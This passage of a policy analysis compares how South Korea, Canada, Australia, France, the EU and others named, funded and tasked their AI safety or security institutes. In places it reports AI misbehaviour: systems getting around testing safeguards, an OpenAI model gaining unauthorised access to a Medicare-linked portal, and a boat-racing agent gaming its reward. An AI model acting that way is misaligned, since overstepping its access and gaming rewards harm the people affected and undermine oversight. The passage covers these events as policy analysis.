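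Kim wanted private companies to specialise in some of this work rather than leave it all to the institute, because testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it is addictive for teenagers. Jung Hyun-jung (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, visited one such company, Selectstar, with the institute. Kim also hoped that other countries would accept Korean test results, so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in every market. This part of his programme is closest to the American emphasis on standards and industry. But he may not have taken the idea from Lutnick, because the network's members had agreed in 2024 to work towards common testing practices.

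Money may limit these plans more than the mandate does. For 2027 the science ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, with only part of the latter going to the institute. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly, obtained the figures, and Park Jong-jin (2026) put the gap at 224 to one in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The safety budget is about 0.3 per cent of the ministry's total. These figures are a better guide than the institute's name to how much the government values safety work.

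### Security policy outside the institute

The AI Basic Act does not cover AI that the state uses only for defence or national security. In March 2025 the government set up a separate body to coordinate this field, the National AI Security Consultative Group. The National Security Office directs the group, and the National Intelligence Service, which is responsible for the country's cyber security, coordinates its work. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges*, by Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim, describes these arrangements. The group started a month after Kyle's speech in Munich, but the Assembly had already separated civilian AI from defence and security by passing the Act before the speech.

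Bae and Kim found the arrangements inadequate because the Act did not use the word "cybersecurity", the ministries' roles overlapped, and the institute had only 14 staff for a long list of duties. They described the British renaming, but recommended a separate institution for threats to national security rather than turning South Korea's own institute into a security institute. Under their proposal, the AI Safety Institute would deal mainly with ethical and safety risks in the private sector.

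The government expanded its security work in 2026 but did not give the institute the lead role. Digital Policy Alert's *AI security redteaming guide* (2026) records that the Korea Internet and Security Agency and the science ministry published a guide to red teaming AI systems on 7 July. In Japan, the safety institute had written the equivalent guide.

The National AI Strategy Committee went further at its first-anniversary event on 8 September, when it announced that security would be a basic principle at every stage of AI, from developing a model to operating it (Park Jong-jin, 2026, *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*). A special committee on security will write a "K-AI" cyber security framework that is meant to be compatible with those of other countries. The National AI Strategy Committee also supports an AI model built for the armed forces and a law on military AI, and it planned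 to open five defence AI centres, starting that month.

In November the committee decided that the government would normally amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws instead of writing new ones. It would draft separate legislation for defence and national security because the Act excludes them, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The decision therefore extends South Korea's division between safety and security into its future laws.

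### Whether the division made a new name unnecessary

Renaming South Korea's institute the "AI Security Institute" would have been awkward. Korean uses "boan" for information security and "anbo" for national security, so the government would have had to choose between them, and other agencies already led both kinds of work. The UK didn't face this choice because the English word "security" covers both. South Korea could expand either kind of work without changing the institute, so officials who wanted more security work didn't need to rename it.

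Britain's case weakens this explanation. Britain also had a signals intelligence agency and a National Cyber Security Centre, but Kyle still renamed the institute. The US also had powerful security agencies, and Lutnick chose a name without "security" in it. A division of labour makes it easier to keep the old name, but evidently does not determine whether a government keeps it. South Korean officials have not publicly given it as their reason.

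The division between safety and security is also incomplete, because the Korea AI Safety Institute works on national security. It describes this work as gathering information on AI risks at home and abroad, finding weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure, and developing countermeasures. The institute's *Organization* page lists this work under the section for policy and international cooperation and model evaluation under a different section, which suggests analysis and advice more than hacking tests. Neither that page nor the one describing the work is dated, so they don't show whether the institute took on the task before or after the British renaming. If the Assembly passed the bill on dangerous models, the Act that established the institute would also refer to national security, and the division would become harder to maintain.

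### "Super Intelligence"

South Korea gave a clearer answer when the US changed its terminology again. On 6 October 2026, a week after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a science ministry official told The Korea Times that the government had no plans to do the same and that the ministry had not considered using the term (Lee, 2026, *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI*). The ministry saw little practical benefit in the change.

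The refusal is good evidence that South Korea does not adopt American terms automatically, even though its institute had been working with the American centre under an agreement for almost a year. It is weaker evidence about coercion, because Trump's order binds only US agencies and there is no sign that the US government had asked South Korea to follow it. The term is also unrelated to the choice between "safety" and "security", and a government could easily reject one American word and accept another.

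The official was responding to a question raised by the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who had used "SI" in front of the National Assembly earlier that day while describing American efforts to lead in advanced AI. Bae told the members that the American ambitions were several times greater than South Korea's original targets, and gave this as one reason for a new state-backed project to build a frontier model. The project is meant to strengthen national security and strategic industries, and will run alongside the existing foundation model programme. Bae openly cited an American policy as a reason for a Korean one, and such evidence is missing for the institute's name. He was responding to competition, which led the government to build a larger model, not to change its safety institute.

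## Canada: a safety institute in a security partnership

The Canadian government created its institute in November 2024 inside a ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, so a minister could probably have renamed it without a vote in parliament, as Kyle did in Britain. Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, a month after the British announcement, and in May he made Evan Solomon the country's first minister for artificial intelligence. They kept the institute's name. But when Canada and Britain renewed their institutes' partnership on "AI safety" in October 2026, they called it a partnership on "AI security".

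### The name under a new government

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, which officials wrote to prepare Solomon for questions in parliament, gives the institute's purpose as advancing scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI systems and providing tools to address them. The note is dated September 2025, but officials must have updated it later, because it covers projects that began in November. They knew about the British change, since they wrote "UK AI Security Institute". They acknowledged that the Paris summit had put more emphasis on adoption and innovation, but maintained that Canada and its closest allies still recognised the importance of building trust in AI.

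Solomon took the same position before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 5 February 2026. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2026), he divided the government's AI policy into three pillars, "build", "empower" and "protect", and placed the institute under "protect", next to privacy law and children's online safety. He also said that "we launched" the institute in 2024. Carney and Trudeau belong to the same party, so the new government had less reason than the Trump administration to distance itself from its predecessor's institute.

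Solomon told the committee that the government wanted data centres and AI companies under Canadian control because "sovereignty is a form of safety". Neither Kyle nor Lutnick had made that argument when renaming their institutes. It allowed Solomon to present industrial policy as a kind of safety policy, so he could talk about growth without dropping the word "safety".

In July 2026 the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute still described its goal as advancing "the science of AI safety" so that governments can understand and act on the risks of advanced systems. It named two groups of risks: synthetic content, including impersonation and fraud, and systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. Lutnick had left synthetic content and loss of control off the American centre's list. But some of the Canadian wording may be out of date, because the institute's page still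 used the international network's old name seven months after the network changed it.

### The strategy of June 2026

Carney's national AI strategy, announced on 4 June 2026, is better evidence because the government wrote it after both renamings. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* keeps the institute's name and promises the institute C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations" of AI models. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, described this as a top-up. It would double the institute's initial funding of C$50 million over five years, although the strategy does not say how many years the new money covers.

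The new money is about 2 per cent of the strategy's C$2.3 billion. The government promised the same amount to a programme to help artists and other creators use AI, and 14 times as much to a fund that gives companies access to computing power.

In the strategy, the Canadian government argued that people will use AI only if they trust it, and called safety "the most fundamental form of trust". The British government had used similar reasoning in 2025 to justify replacing "safety" with "security". The argument would support any name that reassures the public, so it cannot explain why the two governments chose different names.

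Canada's strategy also includes several aims like those Kyle and Lutnick gave their institutes, but it does not assign them to Canada's institute. The government will work with AI companies to protect critical systems from cyber and national security threats. It will also work with the police and intelligence agencies to develop technology against fraud and extortion, whereas Britain put its criminal misuse team inside its institute. The government will renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada, and a new certification programme will help people identify trustworthy AI products. The institute may still contribute to some of this work, since the strategy often says only that "Canada" will act.

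Journalists found little detail on safety in the strategy. Ha (2026) wrote in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* that it did not explain in detail how the government would protect Canadians from AI's harmful effects. Riehl found few details on privacy or regulation, though Carney promised more information within weeks. CFJC Today described the document as "light on timelines and details". These criticisms apply mostly to the planned laws on privacy and online harm. The plan for the institute is more specific and includes a funding amount and three tasks, but the government did not say which models the institute would evaluate or when.

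Some of the distrust predates the strategy. In February, Luc Thériault, an opposition member of the committee, confronted Solomon with a statement in which 160 academics, lawyers and organisations objected that the public consultation put business interests first. Solomon replied that the government was still meeting people and had not settled the strategy in advance.

### Research and testing

The institute pays outside researchers for much of its work. It gave C$27 million, more than half of its original funding, to the research organisation CIFAR to run an independent programme on AI safety. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025. One project helps civil society groups detect organised disinformation campaigns. Davidson also highlights work on safeguards for vulnerable people who use companion chatbots,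 and a study of how reliable 11 leading AI models are.

CIFAR's programme covers algorithmic bias and discrimination as well as cyber-attacks and the loss of human control. In November 2025 it started a project on dialect bias, which aims to make AI models fairer to linguistic minorities. Nine months earlier, Kyle had excluded bias from the British institute's work, the most distinctive limit in the British change. The Canadian institute did not adopt that limit and funded new research on bias.

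The government directs a second group of projects through the National Research Council. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 of these, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety and the risks of autonomous AI agents. It contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the network's multilingual tests, and signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models. None of the projects that the ministry or CIFAR highlighted is mainly about cyber-attacks, so Canada had less security work to build on than Japan when security became more urgent in 2026.

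That year the institute also began to examine a foreign company's safeguards. CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* reported that Solomon had announced the review. Reviewing a company's rules and procedures is different from testing what its models can do. The institute's published role is research, testing and guidance, and the review presumably depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

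Canada also worked with the British institute on safety research after the institute changed its name. In 2025 Canada promised C$1 million to the Alignment Project, the British institute's research fund, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The ministry's briefing note dates the agreement to July, five months after Kyle announced the new name.

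### From "AI safety" to "AI security"

Canada and Britain first agreed on 20 May 2024 to cooperate on AI safety. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) sets out plans for the two countries to lend each other staff, share priority access to a new British computing resource and run a joint research programme on "Systemic AI Safety", meaning AI's effects on society and infrastructure. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* described the partnership as building on the Bletchley Declaration.

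Solomon renewed the partnership in London on 13 October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's statement, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), refers to the 2024 partnership and a 2025 agreement on growth and innovation, but does not mention Bletchley. It says the renewal builds on the two countries' "crucial national security partnership". The table compares the tasks in the statement with the main areas the British government listed in 2024.

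| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Science of AI safety" | "AI security" |
| Staff | A new programme of secondments | "Exploring" staff exchanges |
| Computing power | Shared priority access to a British resource | Not mentioned |
| Joint research | A programme on "Systemic AI Safety" | No named programme |
| Society | Covered by the research programme | Shared lessons on building resilience |
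| Evaluation | Not among the listed areas | Regular exchanges on methods, possible coordinated tests |
| Security standards | Not among the listed areas | Interoperable standards and plans for international ones |
| Sensitive information | Not among the listed areas | Shared through Five Eyes channels where appropriate |

The work on evaluation is less new than it appears in the table. The British list covered only the main areas, and the two institutes had already taken part in joint tests through the network. The clearest additions are security standards and the use of channels in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. In June 2026 its cyber security partners had jointly urged organisations to act on the cyber risks of AI. Under the renewed agreement, Canada and Britain could use the alliance's channels to share findings too sensitive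 to publish, such as a software flaw that a model has discovered.

The partnership is between governments, and they did not specify in their statement which Canadian body will do each task. Canada's intelligence and cyber security agencies may well handle the Five Eyes work. The two governments also recommitted to cooperation between "the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute", with both names unchanged. The agreement is therefore good evidence that Canada expanded its security cooperation, but weaker evidence that it changed the Canadian institute's mandate.

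Canada's other agreements suggest that the word "security" came from the British side. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), signed seven months before the British renewal, uses the term "AI safety". According to the department, that agreement also built on the two countries' earlier joint work on AI-generated content, which partly explains what happened to that subject after it dropped out of the network's list of priorities. Britain's memorandum with Australia used both words, according to the department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Of the three agreements, only the one between Canada and Britain has "security" alone in its title.

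Britain had also been seeking such partners. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wanted to work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. She said the British institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos had made many countries keen to learn from it. Canada may have accepted the British term to gain access to British expertise, or because its own concerns had shifted towards cyber-attacks. The October statement fits either explanation. It also says Solomon had called a meeting of ministers on "AI safety" less than a month earlier, so he had not given up the older word.

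### The same word in French

The English wording has changed from "safety" to "security" since 2024, but the French word is still "sécurité". It appears in both the institute's French name and the French title of the October statement, which describes a partnership "en matière de sécurité".

In November 2026 Canada signed a declaration whose English title refers to "AI safety and security", while the French title uses only "sécurité" for both. The Canadian government publishes its statements in both languages, so a distinction that exists only in English may matter less to its officials than it did to British ones. The new standards and Five Eyes work are therefore better evidence of a shift than the partnership's title, because they are the same in either language.

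### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Three weeks before the London agreement, Carney had signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is mostly about AI systems escaping human control. The statement, dated 21 September, warns of "serious risks to safety and security" and refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

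The signatories wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

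Mandatory testing goes further than Canada's own June strategy, whose chapter on protecting Canadians lists no action that would require companies to test their most advanced models before release. The Call is not binding, so Carney could support the idea internationally without first introducing it at home.

Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, five of the network's ten members, were among the first signatories. The UK, the US, France and Japan had not signed by 22 September, according to The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (2026). South Korea was not on the first list. The Call remained open to other leaders, and Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that Burnham faced pressure to join. A government's choice of name was a poor guide to whether it would support binding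 tests, since the first signatories included neither of the countries that had renamed their institutes and only one of the three that had argued for keeping "safety" in the network's name.

The Call put Canada at odds with Washington. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Lutnick had also told the American centre to resist foreign regulation it considered burdensome, which could easily include mandatory testing. Canada's prime minister would probably not have signed if the country were moving towards the American position on AI.

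Canada's own ambitions were less clear. Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, and Solomon said Canada was advocating regulation "on AI safety and reliability" with its partners. But when reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading these efforts, his answer suggested it was not.

The declaration Canada signed in November was more detailed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and to publishing non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. The framework is to cover loss of control and dangerous misuse,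 such as cyber-attacks and weapons development. The signatories also recognised the international network's role in making test results comparable.

They also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under their oversight. The Canadian institute can do research and test models, but supervising companies would be a new job. To carry out this part of the declaration, Canada would have to give the institute powers that the British and American bodies do not have, or assign the task to another authority.

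## Australia, France, India, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union

Australia had no AI safety institute when Britain and the US renamed theirs, so it could consider both changes when choosing a name. The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, nine months after Kyle's Munich speech and almost six months after Lutnick's statement. France and India had set up their bodies about two weeks before Kyle's speech. The European Commission's AI Office has testing duties set by law. There is much less evidence about Singapore and Kenya.

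### Why Australia used the older name

Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced the institute together. Their press release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), did not mention the British or the American change. Explaining the decision at a press conference, Ayres said Australia had committed to creating the institute in Seoul in May 2024, and Charlton said the government was now delivering on that commitment (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*).

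Officials had given the ministers a similar reason in private. In a briefing that a senior official cleared the day before the announcement, they wrote that it would reaffirm Australia's commitment to work with other countries on AI safety as a signatory to the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts, the last of which Britain and the US had refused to sign. The government later released the briefing under freedom of information law in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), but blacked out several passages, some on grounds of national security and cabinet confidentiality. Officials may have discussed the renamings in those passages.

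The officials must have known about the changes. The briefing mentions the network's meeting in San Diego on 4 and 5 December, after which the network dropped "safety" from its name. In a second briefing, dated February 2026, officials used the network's new name but kept "AI Safety Institute" for their own body. The institute was not due to start work until April, so renaming it then would have caused little disruption.

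A government that carries out an 18-month-old promise will probably use the promise's wording, so the choice of "safety" does not prove that Australia rejected the new labels. But "safety" also had a wider use in Australian policy than in British policy, and "security" would have been an odd word for much of what it covered. The institute belongs to the part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' National AI Plan called *Keep Australians safe*, which also deals with faulty consumer products, online abuse and deepfake pornography. In July 2026 several ministers published a list of "AI safety priorities" through the Attorney-General's Department and mentioned young people in particular.

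### The Australian institute's tasks

The institute is a branch of the industry department, with funding of A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. Officials planned four teams. The first would look for new risks and track harm that AI is already causing, and the second would test advanced models. The third would advise government agencies and work with the intelligence services, and the fourth would handle relations with regulators and check what they do about the risks the institute has identified.

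The table compares the plan with the most distinctive parts of the British and American changes.

| British or American change in 2025 | Australia's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Britain excluded bias | Ministers wanted the institute to help uphold legal standards of fairness |
| Britain set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office | No crime team, but close ties with intelligence agencies |
| The US made its centre the main government contact for industry | The National AI Centre, a separate body, deals with industry and the public |
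| The US left loss of control off its list of tasks | Charlton treated it as the central question |
| The US told its centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation | The institute helps shape international rules "in Australia's interests" |

Ayres and Charlton had promised that the institute would be able to ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law. By February officials were describing it as a body with no statutory powers and no enforcement role. The ministers may have meant only that the institute would give regulators technical help, but a reader of the press release would have expected more.

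Security is more prominent in the partnerships of Australia's AI Safety Institute than in its name. The institute's *About us* page lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber agency, as a technical partner, and mentions agreements on "AI safety and security" with companies that build the most advanced models. The institute's head, Kate Conroy, previously led work on AI in the Royal Australian Air Force. In these respects it resembles the British institute, whose director came from GCHQ. But Australia had these arrangements from the start, so they are not a change of direction, and officials did not say whether they had taken the idea from Britain.

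### What the institute has worked on

Charlton gave the fullest public account in a speech in Sydney in July 2026. In *AI Safety Forum*, he said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He did not name the models or give any results.

He divided AI safety into two "horizons". The near one covers ordinary harm, such as a chatbot that exposes a child to unsuitable material or an unfair automated decision about welfare payments. The far one covers autonomous systems, biological weapons, mass persuasion and "above all, misalignment", in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. He illustrated misalignment with a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI researchers rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more points than finishing the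 race.

Charlton also wanted to "bury the idea that safety and innovation are rivals". Like Kyle, he argued that people will use AI only if they trust it, but he kept the word "safety".

The institute and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, are studying what happens when many AI agents interact, because the group may cause harm even if each agent follows its instructions. They are also looking at how a malicious instruction or a mistake passes from one agent to the next. The national science agency, CSIRO, leads a second project, which studies how people can check the behaviour of very capable systems on a large scale. The institute and British partners support that project, and Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

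Britain clearly influenced Australia's approach. Charlton described the British institute as the acknowledged leader in understanding frontier risks and cited its research agenda of May 2025. The Australian institute had also hired people who had worked at the British one. The agenda appeared three months after Britain renamed its institute, so Australia was learning from the renamed body. But the parts Charlton admired, including autonomous systems and effects on society, were ones Britain had kept from its earlier work, so Australia adopted the substance of that work without the 2025 reframing.

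The institute is small for such a programme. Its funding averages about A$7.5 million a year over its first four years, against at least £60 million a year for the British institute. AAP's *AI on a budget* reported that a Senate committee had heard the same criticism, and that Ayres defended the institute by saying its features were comparable to those of its peers. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall also wanted more ambition. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), she gave the attention to frontier risks a qualified welcome, because AI was already harming Australians. Charlton had acknowledged present harm, but he had left most of it to existing regulators and devoted his speech to the frontier.

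### The Medicare incident and the planned regulator

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the government months later, and in September the government ordered a review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C).

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one, in which no criminal or foreign state had directed the model to break in. Officials were unsure whether it was anything new, so they did not consider early enough what it meant for policy. The technical damage was slight. Under the definition Lin and colleagues proposed, which is based on intent, the incident was a safety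 failure, although it looked like a security breach.

The government accepted all 18 of the reviewers' recommendations. One was to consider making companies report AI safety incidents, including cases of misaligned behaviour, within a fixed time. On 10 November, the day the government released the recommendations, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), a planned law will set "strong safety and security standards" for every frontier AI company that operates in the country. Companies will have to let independent evaluators test their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and notify the government quickly when something goes wrong.

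The regulator will work with the institute, which will provide technical oversight. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White calls the new body an "AI safety regulator" and the companies' duties "security obligations". Albanese used both "safety" and "security" for the same set of standards. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also wanted closer cooperation with the Signals Directorate and the national cyber security office. Australia was therefore expanding its security policy considerably, but it added the new work to a safety institute and a safety regulator.

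The cause of this expansion was at least partly local. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the regulator as a response to the breach. But the government had announced part of the plan, "Australian Standards for AI", in July, before OpenAI disclosed the incident. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, Ayres said these standards would strengthen the country's "resilience, security and economy". The change after the breach seems to have been in the means of enforcement, since in his July speech Charlton still preferred to use existing regulators, each responsible for its own field.

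Lutnick also put the word "standards" in the American centre's name, where it referred to voluntary standards developed with industry. Australia now uses it for rules that companies must obey to do business there. The Australian parliament still has to pass the law, and the government could weaken the standards before then.

### France: a name chosen before Munich

France named its institute INESIA two weeks before Kyle's announcement, so it cannot have copied the British name. Each half of the French name has a separate history. "Évaluation" comes from a domestic debate. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* urged the government in 2024 to create an AI evaluation centre as a first step towards a national AI authority. It argued that France was falling behind Britain, the US and Singapore. By that autumn France had a body called the AI Evaluation Center, and the new institute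 kept the word "evaluation".

"Sécurité" is harder to interpret. Institut Montaigne translated the foreign bodies' names as "Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA", so the French government could have used "sûreté" but did not. The prime minister's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads the institute, which suggests that national security was at least part of the reason.

But France was joining the existing group of safety institutes under a name of its own, and the government did not present INESIA as a break with them. A student association's newsletter from the week of the launch, AEGE's *Bulletin de veille cyber* (2025), connected INESIA with the Seoul declaration and expected it to work with the "AI Safety Institute" in Britain. INESIA's tasks were to analyse risks, evaluate model performance and support regulation.

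The institute is also less of a new organisation than its name suggests. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as bringing together bodies that already existed. There are four of them:

- ANSSI, the national cyber security agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- PEReN, a government unit that gives regulators technical advice on digital platforms
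- LNE, the national testing laboratory

By its own account, LNE had tested AI systems for more than 15 years and completed over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. Much of France's testing work therefore predates every AI safety institute. Those tests mostly checked whether a system performs as it should, rather than whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

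INESIA and its members have since publicised projects on both evaluation and "sécurité", the two words in the institute's name. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* reports that the institute presented work at a science day on how AI affects the security of critical information systems. In October 2026 Inria started a €13.5 million research programme on the "sécurité" and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The declaration France signed with Canada and others in November covers loss of control as well as cyber-attacks, so French officials were using "sécurité" to mean more than protection against human attackers.

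France had also begun to treat this work as a source of international influence. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), published on 7 December, the same day INESIA released new material, describes France as far behind the US and China in building models and as promoting its institute's expertise instead. None of this shows a clear change in the institute's mandate since its launch. National security was among its purposes from the start, so later work on cyber security is not evidence that France moved towards Britain's approach. It is unclear whether the share of such work has grown.

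### India

India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, the day before the French inauguration. India was not a founding member of the network, but it used the network's term "safety" in the institute's name. It chose that name before Britain reframed its own institute, so the choice was not a reaction to Britain. In November 2025 the government published AI governance guidelines meant to encourage responsible adoption, according to Hill's (2025) article on the Australian institute. These national guidelines do not show what the IndiaAI Safety Institute does. It is unclear whether India has changed the institute's name or tasks since its launch, or how much testing the institute has done.

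### The European Union: tasks fixed by law

The European Commission's AI Office never had "safety" in its name. Its tasks are harder to change than those of any other member's institute, because they depend on the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in all EU countries.

The Act places special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the threshold in South Korea's law. The company must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model with adequate cyber security. These duties took effect in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's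 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may also evaluate a model itself if the company's information is not enough.

Like Kyle, a new commissioner could rename the AI Office's testing unit and announce that it would concentrate on security. But companies would still have to report incidents, and the office would still have to assess whether they had reduced the risks. She also could not exclude discrimination just by announcing it, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health, safety and public security. To change any of this, the Commission would have to propose an amendment and persuade the European Parliament and the member states to pass it.

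South Korea's law protects the name of its institute better than it protects the institute. EU law protects the work, and the name of the body that does it matters little.

The Commission could comply with the Act and still enforce it poorly, by starting few investigations, accepting thin evidence from companies or hiring too few testers. The early signs of enforcement are hard to judge. On 10 September 2026, Levy (2026) reported in *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI within the Act's enforceable framework. The article appeared on Brief IA, a small French news site, and is weak evidence by itself. The Act gives enforcement to the Commission, so ENISA would presumably be providing technical help. If the report is right, the EU was using a security agency to carry out part of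 a law on safety and fundamental rights, without having to change the vocabulary of the agency or the law.

### Singapore, Kenya and newer bodies

Singapore still called its institute the Singapore AI Safety Institute in 2026. The institute's known work since the UK reframed its own has been in the network's joint projects, which cover both safety and security. Singapore may have changed the institute's official tasks or spending in ways those projects do not show.

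Kenya joined the network without an institute, and it is unclear whether it has since created one, so it cannot be counted as having either kept or abandoned the old model. Its signature on the September 2026 call for control of frontier models shows that its government supported international testing, but not that Kenya has a body able to do it.

The French wording has spread outside the network at least once. Inria and Chile's science ministry launched a joint AI centre at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Inria Chile's *Paris AI Action Summit* lists a project on "AI Evaluation and Security" among the centre's priorities for that year. The partners planned to work with INESIA on methods for testing the reliability, robustness, cyber security and transparency of AI systems. This is a research project, not a government testing institute, and its name came from Paris before Kyle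 had announced the UK institute's new name. Among government testing institutes founded after both renamings, only Australia's has a well-documented choice of name. It is uncertain how many others exist and which word they use.

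## Explaining the pattern: imitation, pressure or a shared threat

The table compares the network's ten members, and India, on the three levels at which a country could have followed Britain and the US.

| Case | Name | Official tasks | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Changed, February 2025 | Crime added and bias excluded, February 2025 | Mostly continued; bias apparently dropped |
| United States | Changed, June 2025 and autumn 2026 | Standards, foreign rivals and foreign regulation added, June 2025 | Security tests continued; recent assessments of named models cover Chinese ones |
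| Japan | Kept | Security and industry tasks added in a draft, April 2026 | Security became one of three teams by July 2026 |
| South Korea | Kept, in a law in force since January 2026 | Little or no change | Tests of Korean systems; more attention to AI agents in 2026 |
| Canada | Kept, confirmed June 2026 | No clear change | Safety research, including bias from November 2025 |
| Australia | Chose "safety", November 2025 | New, with intelligence partners from the start | Frontier tests and research on agents, 2026 |
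| France | Chose "évaluation" and "sécurité", January 2025 | No clear change | Work on both; the balance is unclear |
| Singapore | Kept | Unclear | Joint tests of safety and security, 2025 |
| Kenya | No known institute | – | – |
| European Commission | Never used "safety" | Set by law; enforcement powers from August 2026 | Tests by the EU's cyber agency, reported September 2026 |
| India | Chose "safety", January 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |

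The last column is the least certain, because few governments publish what their institutes spend on each subject.

### Three ways to count

None of the eight other founding members appears to have renamed its institute after February 2025, but only five could have moved away from the word "safety". Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore already had a body with the word in its name, and Australia chose it for a new institute nine months later. Counting all eight therefore overstates the resistance. With so few cases, two renamings in 2027 would considerably weaken the pattern.

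If the network's new name counts as reframing, the other eight members did follow the UK and US, because they all accepted it. The AI Security Institute lists the same ten members under the new name, so none left in protest. But they decided this jointly, not country by country.

Counting added security tasks gives a third answer, which depends on whether the count covers only the institutes or all of government. Japan's is the only institute that clearly took on new security tasks after February 2025. If security work anywhere in government counts, South Korea, Canada and Australia bring the total to four, and the Commission might be a fifth. But this broader measure would count a government even if it didn't know the AI Security Institute existed.

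There is no evidence linking most of these cases to the British or American change. Canada's October 2026 agreement with Britain comes closest to showing a link, because it used the British term. Most of what Japan wanted to copy from Britain predated the renaming.

### What governments learned from Britain

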